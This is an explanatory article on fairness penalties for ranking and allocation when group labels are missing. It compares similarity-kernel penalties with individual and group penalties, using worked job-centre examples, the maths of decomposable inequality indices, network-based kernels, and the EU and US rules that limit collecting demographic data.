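# Fair ranking and allocation without group labels: similarity-kernel penalties compared with individual and group penalties

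## Fairness in ranking and allocation when group labels are missing

Fair ranking and fair allocation are branches of algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions distribute benefits and burdens among people. An allocation system divides a limited good, such as places on a course or hours of advice, among people who could all use it. A ranking system puts people or items in order, which matters because readers look mostly at the top. Designers usually aim for the most useful result overall, which can leave some people, or some kinds of people, with very little.

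Designers commonly make a ranking or allocation system fairer by measuring how unequally it serves different groups, such as women and men or two ethnic groups, and subtracting from its score a penalty that grows with the inequality. This requires group labels, which are records of who belongs to which group. Often nobody has these labels, and the designer has to penalise something else.

### Sharing a budget and filling a ranking

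Suppose a job centre has twelve hours of an adviser's time to share among four people, Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina. Each person's outcome is the number of hours they get. Ana and Ben belong to one ethnic group, and Carl and Dina to another. Ana and Ben also live near the office, so the adviser loses less of each hour to travel. An hour with either of them is therefore worth 3 points of utility, while an hour with Carl or Dina is worth 2. To maximise total utility, the adviser would spend all twelve hours on Ana and Ben, for 36 points. An equal split of three hours each yields 30.

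*Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Usunier and colleagues, 2023) studies a less tidy version of this problem. The budget is the number of "seeds", the people in a social network who receive a piece of information first, for instance about health or a job. Each newly informed person passes it to each uninformed neighbour with a fixed probability, and the spread stops when a round informs nobody new. A person's outcome is their chance of being informed. The designer chooses only the seeds, so people far from every seed may well hear nothing.

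A ranking distributes readers' attention, which is scarce. The standard model gives each position a weight that represents how likely a reader is to look there. The weight is largest at the top, and the model assumes that it depends only on the position. An item's exposure is the weight of its position or, if the system varies the order between visits, the average of that weight across visits.

Suppose a recruiter's search returns two candidates with relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and the two positions have weights of 1 and 0.5. Sorting by score gives the first candidate an exposure of 1 and the second 0.5, so a 0.01 difference in relevance becomes a twofold difference in exposure. Utility, the sum of each candidate's relevance times exposure, is 1.195. If the system instead tosses a coin for the top position on each visit, both candidates get an average exposure of 0.75, and utility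 falls by about 0.2%, to 1.1925. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.2, the same coin toss would reduce utility by 17%.

The exposures add up to 1.5 in either order. So a ranking also allocates a fixed total of exposure, but nobody can receive more than the top position's weight. The people who receive the good can also be the readers. For example, a job advert might appear high on men's screens and low on women's. The outcome is then the advert's exposure to each user. Liu, Usunier and colleagues test this version.

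### Putting a number on inequality

A penalty needs a measure of inequality, and economists have long agreed on some conditions for one. The measure should not depend on who gets which outcome, and it should be zero only when everyone has the same amount. It should not change if every outcome is multiplied by the same factor, or if the population is duplicated along with its outcomes. Moving some of the good from a better-off person to a worse-off one should reduce it.

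The squared coefficient of variation meets all of these conditions. It is the variance of the outcomes divided by the square of their mean. If the adviser gives Ana and Ben five hours each and Carl and Dina one each, the mean is 3, each person's hours differ from it by 2, the variance is 4 and the index is 4/9, or 0.44. If the adviser moves one hour from Ana to Dina, the index drops to 0.28. Multiplying everyone's hours by ten does not change it.

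The group index measures inequality between groups. It is the same index, computed after replacing each person's outcome with their group's average. For the hours 5, 5, 1, 1 (in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina), this replacement changes nothing, so the group index is also 0.44. For 5, 1, 5, 1, both groups average three hours, so the group index is zero, although the index over individuals is still 0.44. For 5, 3, 3, 1, the index over individuals is 0.22. Half of that comes from the gap between the group averages of 4 and 2, and half from differences inside the groups.

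Inequality within groups and inequality between groups always add up to the total. Economists call this property additive decomposability, and all the generalised entropy indices have it. One of these indices is half the squared coefficient of variation. The factor of one half doesn't matter, because doubling the weight on the penalty cancels it. Liu, Usunier and colleagues build on decomposability because it defines "inequality between groups" before they try to do without group labels.

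The index weights each group by its size, so poor service to a small minority can have little effect on it. If 96 people out of 100 get three hours each and the four members of a minority get one hour each, the group index is about 0.02. If two groups of fifty get three hours and one hour per person, the gap is still two hours, but the index is 0.25. A designer can give members of small groups more weight, which Liu, Usunier and colleagues call reasonable in some contexts but leave out of their experiments.

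### Utility minus a weighted penalty

With an index in hand, the objective for both kinds of problem fits on one line. The system chooses the allocation or ranking that maximises

total utility − β × unfairness penalty

where β (beta) is a number, zero or larger, that the designer sets. It works as a price: how many points of utility the designer would give up to lower the penalty by one. Here is what it does at the job centre when the penalty is the group index and the adviser splits each group's hours evenly.

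| β | Hours each for Ana and Ben | Hours each for Carl and Dina | Total utility | Group index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 34 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 31 | 0.03 |
| very large | 3 | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Giving up the first two points of utility lowers the index by 0.56, the next two by 0.33, and the last two by only 0.11. The same reduction in the index therefore takes more utility near perfect equality, and with a squared index like this one, no finite β quite reaches perfect equality here.

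β has no natural value. It depends on the units of utility and on the scale of the penalty, so running two different penalties at β = 9 and comparing the results would be meaningless. Researchers instead run each penalty at many values of β, plot utility against inequality, and ask which penalty gives the better curve. They also adapt the index to the job. For rankings, Liu, Usunier and colleagues use a close relative of the standard deviation and skip the division by the mean. Total exposure is constant anyway, and without the division the penalty is convex, which makes the best ranking much easier to find.

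Some designers instead set a minimum for every average, or repeatedly raise the lowest one. They still have to choose what to average and over whom.

### Group fairness, and two things called individual fairness

Group fairness requires a system to serve groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, comparably well. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) list the main versions in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group. Equalised odds requires the same error rates, and predictive parity requires positive decisions to be right equally often. The last two need a record of who truly qualified, and no such record exists for hours of advice. A penalty on the gap between group averages is closest to demographic parity and is open to the same standard objection,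 that two groups may differ in what they need.

People use the term "individual fairness" for two different aims. In the ranking experiments of Liu, Usunier and colleagues, the baseline called "Individual" penalises differences in exposure between all users. This is an individual-level penalty, and its ideal is the same outcome for everyone.

The older and better-known meaning, from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is that similar people should get similar treatment. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the usual formal version, which uses a distance between people, based on relevant features, and a distance between outcomes. For every pair of people, the distance between their outcomes may be at most L times the distance between the people, where L is a fixed number. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and L is 2, their scores may differ by at most 0.2. Two applicants who are far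 apart may get very different scores. Choosing the distance between people is difficult and depends heavily on the field, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues give as the reason this kind of fairness is less common in applied work. A similar-treatment penalty is a penalty on differences in outcomes between similar people.

In the job centre example, treating similar people alike conflicts with closing the gap between groups. Suppose people are similar if they live near each other, so that Ana resembles Ben and Carl resembles Dina. Allocating the hours 5, 5, 1, 1 treats similar people exactly alike but leaves a large gap between the ethnic groups. Allocating 5, 1, 5, 1 closes that gap completely but treats both pairs of neighbours differently. An individual-level penalty is 0.44 for both divisions, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The conflict also arises outside this toy example. Benítez-Peña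 and colleagues explain that equal acceptance rates often require a different threshold for each group, which gives different answers to near-identical applicants from different groups.

### Why the labels are missing

Group labels are most often missing because nobody collected them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, describe an organisation that uses AI to pick the best candidates from application letters and wants to check whether the system wrongly rejects people of a certain ethnicity. It usually cannot, because it does not know its applicants' ethnicity and may not be allowed to find out.

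In the European Union, the obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or age, so a European employer can look for a gender gap more easily than an ethnic one. Explicit consent lifts the ban in most cases, as does a substantial public interest with a basis in EU or national law.

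The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as developers of recruitment or credit-scoring tools, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

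An organisation may use the data only if it cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the data, control access to them, keep them from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to test for bias.

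This suits a one-off audit better than a group penalty inside a system that computes new rankings every day and needs the labels each time. On a plain reading, the first condition also means that the better a method without labels works, the weaker the legal case for using the labels. Permission to process ethnicity data is also of little use to an organisation that has no such data.

The GDPR may also change. A separate package of amendments would allow sensitive data to be used, with safeguards, to train AI models. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

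In American credit law, by contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. One exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance and must tell applicants that they need not answer. For loans secured by the applicant's home, lenders must ask so that regulators can monitor them. A mortgage lender may therefore have group labels that a credit card issuer lacks.

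The CFPB's summary of its 2026 amendments, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, mentions no change to this ban. The April amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful for its discriminatory effect, even without intent. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the written arguments in a court challenge will run until 12 January 2027. For now, American lenders outside the exceptions may not ask for the labels, and they have less reason under Regulation B to want them.

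Some applicants also decline to disclose their group. They may differ from the applicants who do disclose it, so averages over only those who answer can mislead. A lender running a self-test may fill in missing labels from an observer's impression or the applicant's surname, so some recorded labels are guesses. Companies that infer labels statistically also rely on guesses, on a larger scale.

Finally, an organisation can have labels that are too coarse. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the finer categories of race and ethnicity from its rule on small-business lending data, which lenders must follow from January 2028. A lender that collects only the categories the rule requires will be unable to see a gap between two communities that share one broad category. Overlapping identities cause a similar problem even when each label is accurate. In the earlier example, where the hours are 5, 1, 5, 1,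 Ana and Dina are women and Ben and Carl are men. The two ethnic groups average three hours each, and so do women and men. Both group indices are therefore zero, even though the women of one ethnic group and the men of the other get five times as much as everybody else. Penalising every combination of attributes would catch this, but the number of combinations grows quickly and they soon contain almost nobody. Liu, Usunier and colleagues add that some groups in need of protection appear in no anti-discrimination law, so no form records them.

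A designer can add any of three penalties to the objective. The group penalty increases with inequality between the average outcomes of labelled groups. The individual penalty increases with inequality between all individuals, whether or not they are similar. The kernel penalty, which needs no group labels, increases with inequality between neighbourhood averages. A person's neighbourhood average is the average outcome of the people around them, with more weight on those who are more similar to that person.

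## How a similarity kernel replaces group labels in the mathematics

Liu, Usunier and colleagues derive the kernel penalty from the ordinary formula for inequality between groups. That formula needs labels at only one step, where it replaces each person's outcome with their group's average. This step can use a different kind of average, provided the rest of the mathematics still holds.

### Inequality within and between labelled groups

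The derivation starts from the generalised entropy indices. For n people with outcomes y₁ to yₙ and a mean outcome of μ, the index is

F(y) = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σᵢ [(yᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The sum runs over all n people, and the designer chooses the number α (alpha). At α = 0 and α = 1, this expression would divide by zero, so a version with logarithms replaces it. At α = 2, the index is the variance divided by twice the squared mean, which is half the squared coefficient of variation. The figures below are therefore half what the index in the previous section would give.

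Suppose the job centre now has eight hours to share. Ana gets four, Ben two, and Carl and Dina one each. The mean is 2, the variance is 1.5, and the index is 1.5/8, or 0.1875. Replacing each person's hours with their group's average gives 3, 3, 1 and 1, which have a variance of 1, so the inequality between the two ethnic groups is 1/8, or 0.125. The remaining 0.0625 is inequality within the groups, all of it between Ana and Ben, since Carl and Dina get the same.

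*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the within-group part. Each group contributes its own index, multiplied by its share of the population and by (μ_g/μ)^α, where μ_g is the group's average and μ is the overall mean. Ana and Ben's own index is 1/18, they are half the population, and their average is 1.5 times the overall mean, so they contribute 1/18 × 0.5 × 2.25, which is the missing 0.0625. The last factor gives more weight to inequality within better-off groups. If Carl got twice as much as Dina, just as Ana gets twice as much as Ben, and Carl and Dina's average stayed at one hour, their contribution would be a ninth of Ana and Ben's.

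The choice of α also affects how much of the inequality counts as inequality between groups, which in this example is 67% at α = 2, 75% at α = 1 and 83% at α = 0. Lower values give more weight to people who get very little, and higher values to people who get a great deal. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, applied the indices to the exposure that recommender systems give to providers such as breweries and game publishers. When they compared eight fairness methods on beer reviews, using one of their two underlying recommenders, FairRec left the least inequality at α = 0 and 0.5, and ElasticRank left the least at α = 1 and 2.

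At α = 0 the index is also undefined if anyone gets nothing. Li and colleagues avoided this by adding a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. On data from the game shop Steam, one recommender gave 23 of 42 publishers no exposure, and raising the constant from a trillionth to a millionth of the mean cut the index from 15.4 to 7.9. Because it depends so heavily on an arbitrary constant, the index would make a poor penalty at α = 0. At α = 2 it can be computed with zeros and needs no added constant, and the examples below all use that value.

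### Neighbourhood averages in place of group averages

Instead of labels, the designer now has a similarity matrix S. Its entry Sᵢⱼ is a non-negative number that says how similar person i is to person j. Dividing every entry by the total of its column gives the kernel K, and the neighbourhood averages are

A(K, y) = Ky / K1

where **1** is a column of ones and the division goes entry by entry. For Ana, the top half of the fraction adds up everybody's hours, each multiplied by the weight in Ana's row of K. The bottom half adds up the weights alone.

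The kernel penalty is the inequality between these averages:

F(A(K, y), K1)

The second argument tells the index how much each neighbourhood counts. The group index weights groups by size, and the kernel penalty weights each neighbourhood by the total of its row in K. Written out, the weighted index is

F(x, w) = 1 / (α(α − 1)) × Σᵢ (wᵢ / Σw) × [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

with μ now the weighted mean of the x's.

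Suppose two people in the same ethnic group have a similarity of 1 and two people in different groups have a similarity of 1/3. Each column of S sums to 8/3, so the entries of K are 3/8 within groups and 1/8 across them. Ana's neighbourhood average is (3/8 × 4) + (3/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) = 2.5 hours. Ben's is the same, and Carl's and Dina's are both 1.5. The kernel penalty is 0.03125.

That is a quarter of the between-group inequality, although nobody's hours have changed. Every average now includes some people from the other group, so the gap between averages shrinks from two hours to one, and the index squares the gap. Liu, Usunier and colleagues prove that for two groups of equal size, with similarity p within groups and q across them, the kernel penalty is the between-group inequality multiplied by ((p − q)/(p + q))².

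The value of the kernel penalty is therefore a bad estimate of how unequal the groups are, but it can still work as a penalty. In this example, it is one quarter of the group penalty however the adviser divides the hours, so making β four times as large gives exactly the effect of the group penalty. This relies on having two equal groups and only two levels of similarity. When similarities vary from pair to pair, as real ones do, no single change to β corrects the distortion.

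### Why the columns must add up to one

Each column of K shows how one person's outcome is divided among the neighbourhoods. The column adds up to one, so each person's outcome has the same total weight, however many people resemble them.

Suppose instead that Ana resembles everybody, while Ben, Carl and Dina each resemble only Ana and themselves, and that all these similarities are 1. If the designer used S without normalising it, Ana would hold four-tenths of the total weight, and the overall mean would be 2.4 hours instead of the true 2. The outcomes of people who resemble many others would count more than other people's, so the index would not measure inequality in the actual population. Normalising S restores the mean to 2 and gives a kernel penalty of about 0.015.

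With that condition in place, total inequality still splits exactly in two. This is Proposition 1 of Liu, Usunier and colleagues, which they call generalised additive decomposability:

F(y) = Σᵢ (wᵢ/n) × (aᵢ/μ)^α × F(y, Kᵢ) + F(A(K, y), K1)

Here aᵢ is the average of neighbourhood i, Kᵢ is its row of weights, and wᵢ is the sum of that row. The first term measures inequality within neighbourhoods and has the same form as the within-group term of Speicher and colleagues. The second is the kernel penalty. The proposition holds for every generalised entropy index and every kernel whose columns sum to one, as long as all outcomes are positive.

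At α = 2, the proposition follows from the law of total variance. Suppose we pick a person at random, then pick a neighbourhood using that person's column of K as the probabilities, which requires the column to add up to one. The variance of outcomes then equals the average variance inside a neighbourhood plus the variance of the neighbourhood averages. Dividing both sides by 2μ² gives the proposition.

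The general proof uses copies of people. In the example with similarities of 1 and 1/3, multiplying K by eight turns its entries into the whole numbers 3 and 1. We make eight copies of each person and sort them into four groups, one for each neighbourhood. Ana's and Ben's groups each receive three copies of Ana, three of Ben, one of Carl and one of Dina. Carl's and Dina's groups each receive one copy of Ana, one of Ben, three of Carl and three of Dina. These groups do not overlap, so the ordinary split applies to them. Their averages are 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the same as the neighbourhood averages calculated earlier. Copying everybody the same number of times does not change the index, so the split also holds for the original four people.

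If a kernel's entries are all fractions, multiplying them by a common denominator gives a table of whole numbers. A continuity argument then covers kernels whose entries are not all fractions.

It follows that the kernel penalty can never be negative or exceed total inequality, and that it does not measure inequality inside a neighbourhood. Suppose the adviser gives Ana four hours, Ben none, and Carl and Dina two each. Both groups now average two hours, so the group penalty is zero, and so is the kernel penalty with similarities of 1 and 1/3. Yet Ben has lost all his hours, and total inequality has risen from 0.1875 to 0.25.

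Speicher and colleagues prove that this is a general risk for group penalties. They compare two models that meet the same accuracy requirement, one chosen to minimise total inequality and the other to minimise only the between-group part. If the two differ in between-group inequality, the second model must have more inequality within groups and more in total. The only property of groups the proof uses is that total inequality is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part, so by Proposition 1 the result also holds for kernels.

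### Block kernels, the identity matrix and the cases around them

A designer who has labels can recover the group penalty from the formula by setting Kᵢⱼ to 1 divided by the size of the group when i and j belong to the same group, and to 0 otherwise. Each row then adds up to one, and each neighbourhood average is exactly a group average. This matrix is called a block kernel because its non-zero entries form square blocks along the diagonal when people are listed by group. For the job centre, every entry is 1/2 or 0, and the penalty is 0.125.

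The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so when it is the similarity kernel, each person resembles only themselves. Each neighbourhood average is then that person's own outcome. This gives the individual-level penalty, which is the index over all individuals. According to the thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), this penalty is common in recommender research, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity.

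| Kernel | Neighbourhood averages (Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina) | Kernel penalty | Inequality inside neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Blocks from the group labels | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Similarity 1 within groups, 1/3 across | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.03125 | 0.15625 |
| Everybody equally similar | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The kernel in the bottom row treats the whole population as one group. Every neighbourhood average equals the overall mean, so the penalty is zero for any division of the hours and has no effect. A kernel that treats people as too similar approaches this case.

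A kernel can also group the wrong people together. If it paired Ana with Carl and Ben with Dina, the averages would be 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, and the penalty would again be 0.03125. We therefore cannot tell from the penalty alone whether the kernel has blurred the right groups or found the wrong ones. Finding the wrong groups is much worse, because a larger β can make up for blurring but not for wrong pairs.

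The identity and block kernels also show that group and individual-level penalties differ only in how finely they divide the population. Speicher and colleagues reach the same conclusion without kernels. When they split groups further, for example from race alone to race combined with gender, the between-group part of inequality rises or stays the same. Once every group contains one person, it equals total inequality. A kernel also allows partial and overlapping membership. Dina can resemble Carl strongly and Ana slightly without being assigned to a group.

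### Building the kernel from a social network

The mathematics leaves open where the similarities come from. Liu, Usunier and colleagues take them from social networks and rely on homophily, the tendency of people who share an attribute to be connected. If people mostly befriend others of their own ethnicity, two people in the same part of the network probably have the same ethnicity.

The links themselves would make a crude kernel, since two members of a community may well have no direct link. The method therefore first gives each person a position, described by d coordinates, using a technique called Laplacian eigenmaps. The technique chooses the coordinates to minimise the sum, over all links, of the squared distance between the two people linked. Because putting everybody in the same place would make this sum zero, the technique also requires each coordinate to vary by a fixed amount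 and to carry different information from the others.

The method finds the coordinates with a standard calculation. It forms the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the links and the number of links each person has, and takes the eigenvectors with the d smallest non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every person one coordinate. In a connected network, the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero carries no information about communities, so the method skips it.

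The next step measures the similarity of two people as the cosine of the angle between their positions, seen from the origin. It is 1 if they lie in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they lie in opposite directions. A kernel cannot have negative weights, so the method subtracts the smallest similarity in the network from all of them and divides by the range, which makes the values run from 0 to 1. It then normalises the columns. The formula also multiplies the whole matrix by n, but this has no effect because neither the averages nor the index depends on the scale of the weights.

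Suppose that among the job centre's four clients, Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Carl, Carl knows Dina, and there are no other links. With one coordinate per client, Ana and Ben get positive values, and Carl and Dina get negative ones. The cosine between two clients is 1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ, and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. This produces exactly the block kernel, with a penalty of 0.125, without anyone supplying group labels.

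Using two coordinates gives a much worse result for the same network. The second eigenvector separates the ends of the chain from its middle. Ana's vector is now at right angles to both Ben's and Dina's, so after rescaling, her similarity is 0.5 both to Ben, who is her friend, and to Dina, who is at the far end of the chain. The penalty falls to 0.039.

The number of dimensions therefore matters, although less in networks of realistic size. Liu, Usunier and colleagues simulated networks made of blocks of 100 people, with a 20% chance of a link between two people in the same block and a 5% chance between people in different blocks. With 16 dimensions, far more than that network needed, people in the same block were still visibly more similar to each other than to outsiders. With 16 blocks and only 8 dimensions, the kernel still recovered most of the structure. These simulated networks contain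 only block structure and random variation, the case that Laplacian eigenmaps handle best.

For a real network without labels, the designer can choose d from the pattern of the Laplacian's eigenvalues. In the experiments on spreading information, labels were held back for scoring, and the reported d was the value that most reduced inequality between the labelled groups. The labels therefore had some influence on the kernel, but the advantage was probably small because other values of d did about as well. In the ranking test on users of the music service Last.fm, who came from nine countries, the best value was 17.

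Rescaling also means that only the least similar pair in the network is certain to get a similarity of zero. If that pair has a cosine of −1, any two people whose vectors are at right angles get 0.5. With two equal groups, a similarity of 0.5 across them would reduce the kernel penalty to a ninth of the group penalty, so a designer who switched to the kernel and kept the old β would penalise inequality much less.

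People with few links are a practical difficulty. The experiments excluded anyone with fewer than five neighbours from three of the four networks, and kept only the largest connected part of all four. A deployed system cannot drop its least connected users, who may be the ones it serves worst, so it would need another source of similarity data for them.

Proposition 1 does not depend on eigenmaps. The authors name several alternatives, including graph neural networks and models built to predict missing links, and say the best choice will differ from network to network.

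### Why the authors do not detect communities instead

A more obvious way to use a network is to treat its clusters as groups and apply the usual group penalty. Community detection algorithms can find these clusters, which have many links inside them and few between them. This amounts to building a block kernel from guessed labels.

Liu, Usunier and colleagues object to clustering on privacy grounds, because putting people in clusters amounts to inferring group memberships that they may have chosen not to disclose. They also object that the clusters are often wrong. Some networks have a dense core and a loose periphery, or small communities nested inside larger ones, and a single division into clusters fits neither. The clusters also change with the algorithm's settings. A person on the border between two clusters has to go into one of them, and if it is the wrong one, that person's whole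 outcome counts toward the wrong average. With a kernel, a small error in similarity causes a small error in the averages.

The second objection is stronger. The privacy argument is weak because a kernel that works well contains nearly the same information as the labels. Spectral clustering, a standard method of community detection, uses the same eigenvectors and adds one step that sorts people into clusters. Anyone who has the kernel can do that step in minutes. The paper acknowledges that its approach gives no formal privacy guarantee, and calls it "reasonably privacy respecting" because no stage of it infers a sensitive attribute. That is true of the procedure, but an organisation would still have to guard the kernel as carefully as the labels.

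### The same formula for ranked items

In the ranking test of Liu, Usunier and colleagues, the kernel connects users, as in the job advert example. The penalty measures how unequal an item's exposure is between neighbourhoods of users, averaged over all items.

The mathematics works equally well the other way round. Let eⱼ be the total exposure of item j, and let K hold similarities between items. The objective becomes

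total utility − β × F(A(K, e), K1)

and the system now loses points if whole clusters of similar items sit low in the rankings.

Using a similarity kernel requires only a small change to existing measures. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) computes the exposure of item groups from a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each document and a column for each group. If each document belongs to exactly one group, multiplying this table by its own transpose gives a similarity matrix with a 1 for each pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. Normalising the matrix's columns produces the block kernel. A designer without labels would replace the zeros and ones in the similarity matrix with graded similarities. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) covers the extreme case where each item is its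 own group, which corresponds to the identity matrix.

The choice of penalty can matter even more for items than for people. Suppose four songs, two folk and two jazz, fill positions with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These are Ana's, Ben's, Carl's and Dina's hours divided by four, so with both folk songs on top the indices are the same as before: 0.1875 over individual songs and 0.125 between genres. If the second folk song moves to last place, the index between genres drops to 0.03125, but the index over individual songs stays at 0.1875 because the same four weights are still shared among four songs. An individual penalty is therefore the same for all 24 orders and can fall only if the system varies the order between visits. A group or kernel penalty can improve even a single, fixed ranking, because its value depends on which songs are in which positions.

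Some items are more relevant than others, so equal exposure is not always the right goal. Li and colleagues suggest dividing each provider's exposure by a target, which could be proportional to relevance, and measuring inequality between the resulting ratios. The same change would work inside the kernel penalty.

Deciding what the item kernel should contain is harder. According to *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), researchers usually compute similarity between items from their features. Homophily gives a reason to expect friends to share an ethnicity, but there is no similar reason to expect two songs with the same tempo to have singers of the same gender. A kernel built from sound would spread exposure across musical styles, making a list more varied but not necessarily fairer to any group of artists. Links between artists, such as joint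 recordings, might be a better source of similarity data.

As of December 2026, the item version appears to be untested. The closest studies each lack one part of it. *Individually Fair Ranking* (2021) uses similarity between items, but for a similar-treatment penalty, which penalizes giving similar items different positions. Li and colleagues split the inequality in providers' exposure into within-group and between-group parts, but only for known groups, defined by catalogue size and by popularity. They write that their split does not apply directly when group memberships are unknown, and propose estimating the memberships as future work. Given similarities between providers, Proposition 1 would produce a split without estimating memberships, though the result would still depend on which similarities were used. On the Steam data, most methods showed a much larger between-group share when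 publishers were grouped by popularity than when they were grouped by catalogue size.

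## Why treating similar people alike is a different aim

A similar-treatment penalty increases when similar people get different outcomes. It favours very different allocations from the kernel penalty, but the two are easy to confuse because they can use the same similarity matrix, and one version of the similar-treatment penalty also uses neighbourhood averages.

### Three ways to require similar treatment

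The oldest version is the rule from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' 2012 paper, which first appeared online as *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). In symbols, it is

|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L × d(i, j)

for every pair of people i and j, where d(i, j) is the distance between them and L is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), illustrates it with two college applicants who have nearly the same grades and test scores and went to the same school, although one comes from a poorer family. The distance leaves out family wealth, so the applicants are only 0.01 apart. If L is 1, admission scores of 0.9 and 0.7 break the rule by a wide margin.

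The rule applies to every pair, which makes it expensive to enforce. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, tried to correct an existing model by finding the outputs closest to the model's own that satisfied the condition. A thousand people already form about half a million pairs. The corrected outputs also ended up far from the original ones, which hurt accuracy, because the rule restricts pairs who are not much alike as well as those who are. The authors therefore replaced it with a penalty on similar pairs only:

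½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j, and it is zero for pairs beyond a chosen distance. This sum is called the Laplacian penalty because multiplying a matrix called the graph Laplacian by the outcomes on both sides gives the same result. Suppose a model scores two people 4 and 0, their similarity is 1, and the penalty has the same weight as the squared changes to the scores. The adjusted scores that minimize the total are 2.67 and 1.33. InFoRM, a 2020 method by Kang and colleagues for making graph mining results individually fair, uses the same kind of penalty.

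A Laplacian penalty can show which pairs get inconsistent treatment, but not which individuals are out of line with the people around them. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, instead subtract from each person's outcome the weighted average of their neighbours' outcomes. They call the difference a residual and penalise the mean of the squared residuals:

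(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼ)²

Each row of the matrix P sums to one. Zhao and Ng's Proposition 1 connects this residual penalty to the Lipschitz rule. If every pair within a distance τ satisfies the rule with constant c, nobody's outcome differs from any neighbour's by more than cτ, so it also stays within cτ of the neighbours' average. The converse fails because differences can cancel. If Ben gets two hours and his two neighbours get four and none, Ben's residual is zero even though his outcome differs from each of theirs by two hours.

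### The same hours under each penalty

The table compares the penalties on the job centre's four clients, using the block kernel in which Ana resembles Ben and Carl resembles Dina. To put both similar-treatment penalties on the same scale as the other two, it adds up the squared residuals instead of averaging them, and divides both penalties by twice the population times the squared mean.

| Hours (Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina) | Individual-level penalty | Kernel penalty | Laplacian penalty | Residual penalty |
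|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In the first row, all the inequality is between the two ethnic groups, so both similar-treatment penalties are zero. In the second, all of it is between Ana and Ben, so the kernel penalty is zero. In every row, the kernel penalty and either similar-treatment penalty add up to the individual-level penalty. With a block kernel, then, the kernel penalty measures the inequality between groups, and a similar-treatment penalty measures the inequality within them.

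A designer who confuses the two aims could fail to fix the original problem. With twelve hours to share, the adviser maximised utility by giving Ana and Ben six hours each and Carl and Dina none. This allocation gives the same hours to both people in each similar pair, so its similar-treatment penalty is zero, and no value of β would move any hours to Carl or Dina.

The residual penalty is the easiest to mistake for the kernel penalty because both use neighbourhood averages. The kernel penalty compares these averages with one another, while the residual penalty compares each person with the average of their own neighbourhood.

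### How much weight a group gap gets

Real similarity matrices rarely form clean blocks, but we can see how they treat inequality by replacing each person's outcome with their neighbourhood average. With the block kernel, a gap between the two groups stays the same, while a difference between Ana and Ben disappears. Other matrices also have patterns of inequality that averaging shrinks without changing their shape, each by a factor l, the pattern's eigenvalue. This factor is close to 1 when outcomes change gradually across a network, because most people's neighbours do about as well as they do, and close to 0 when outcomes differ sharply between neighbours.

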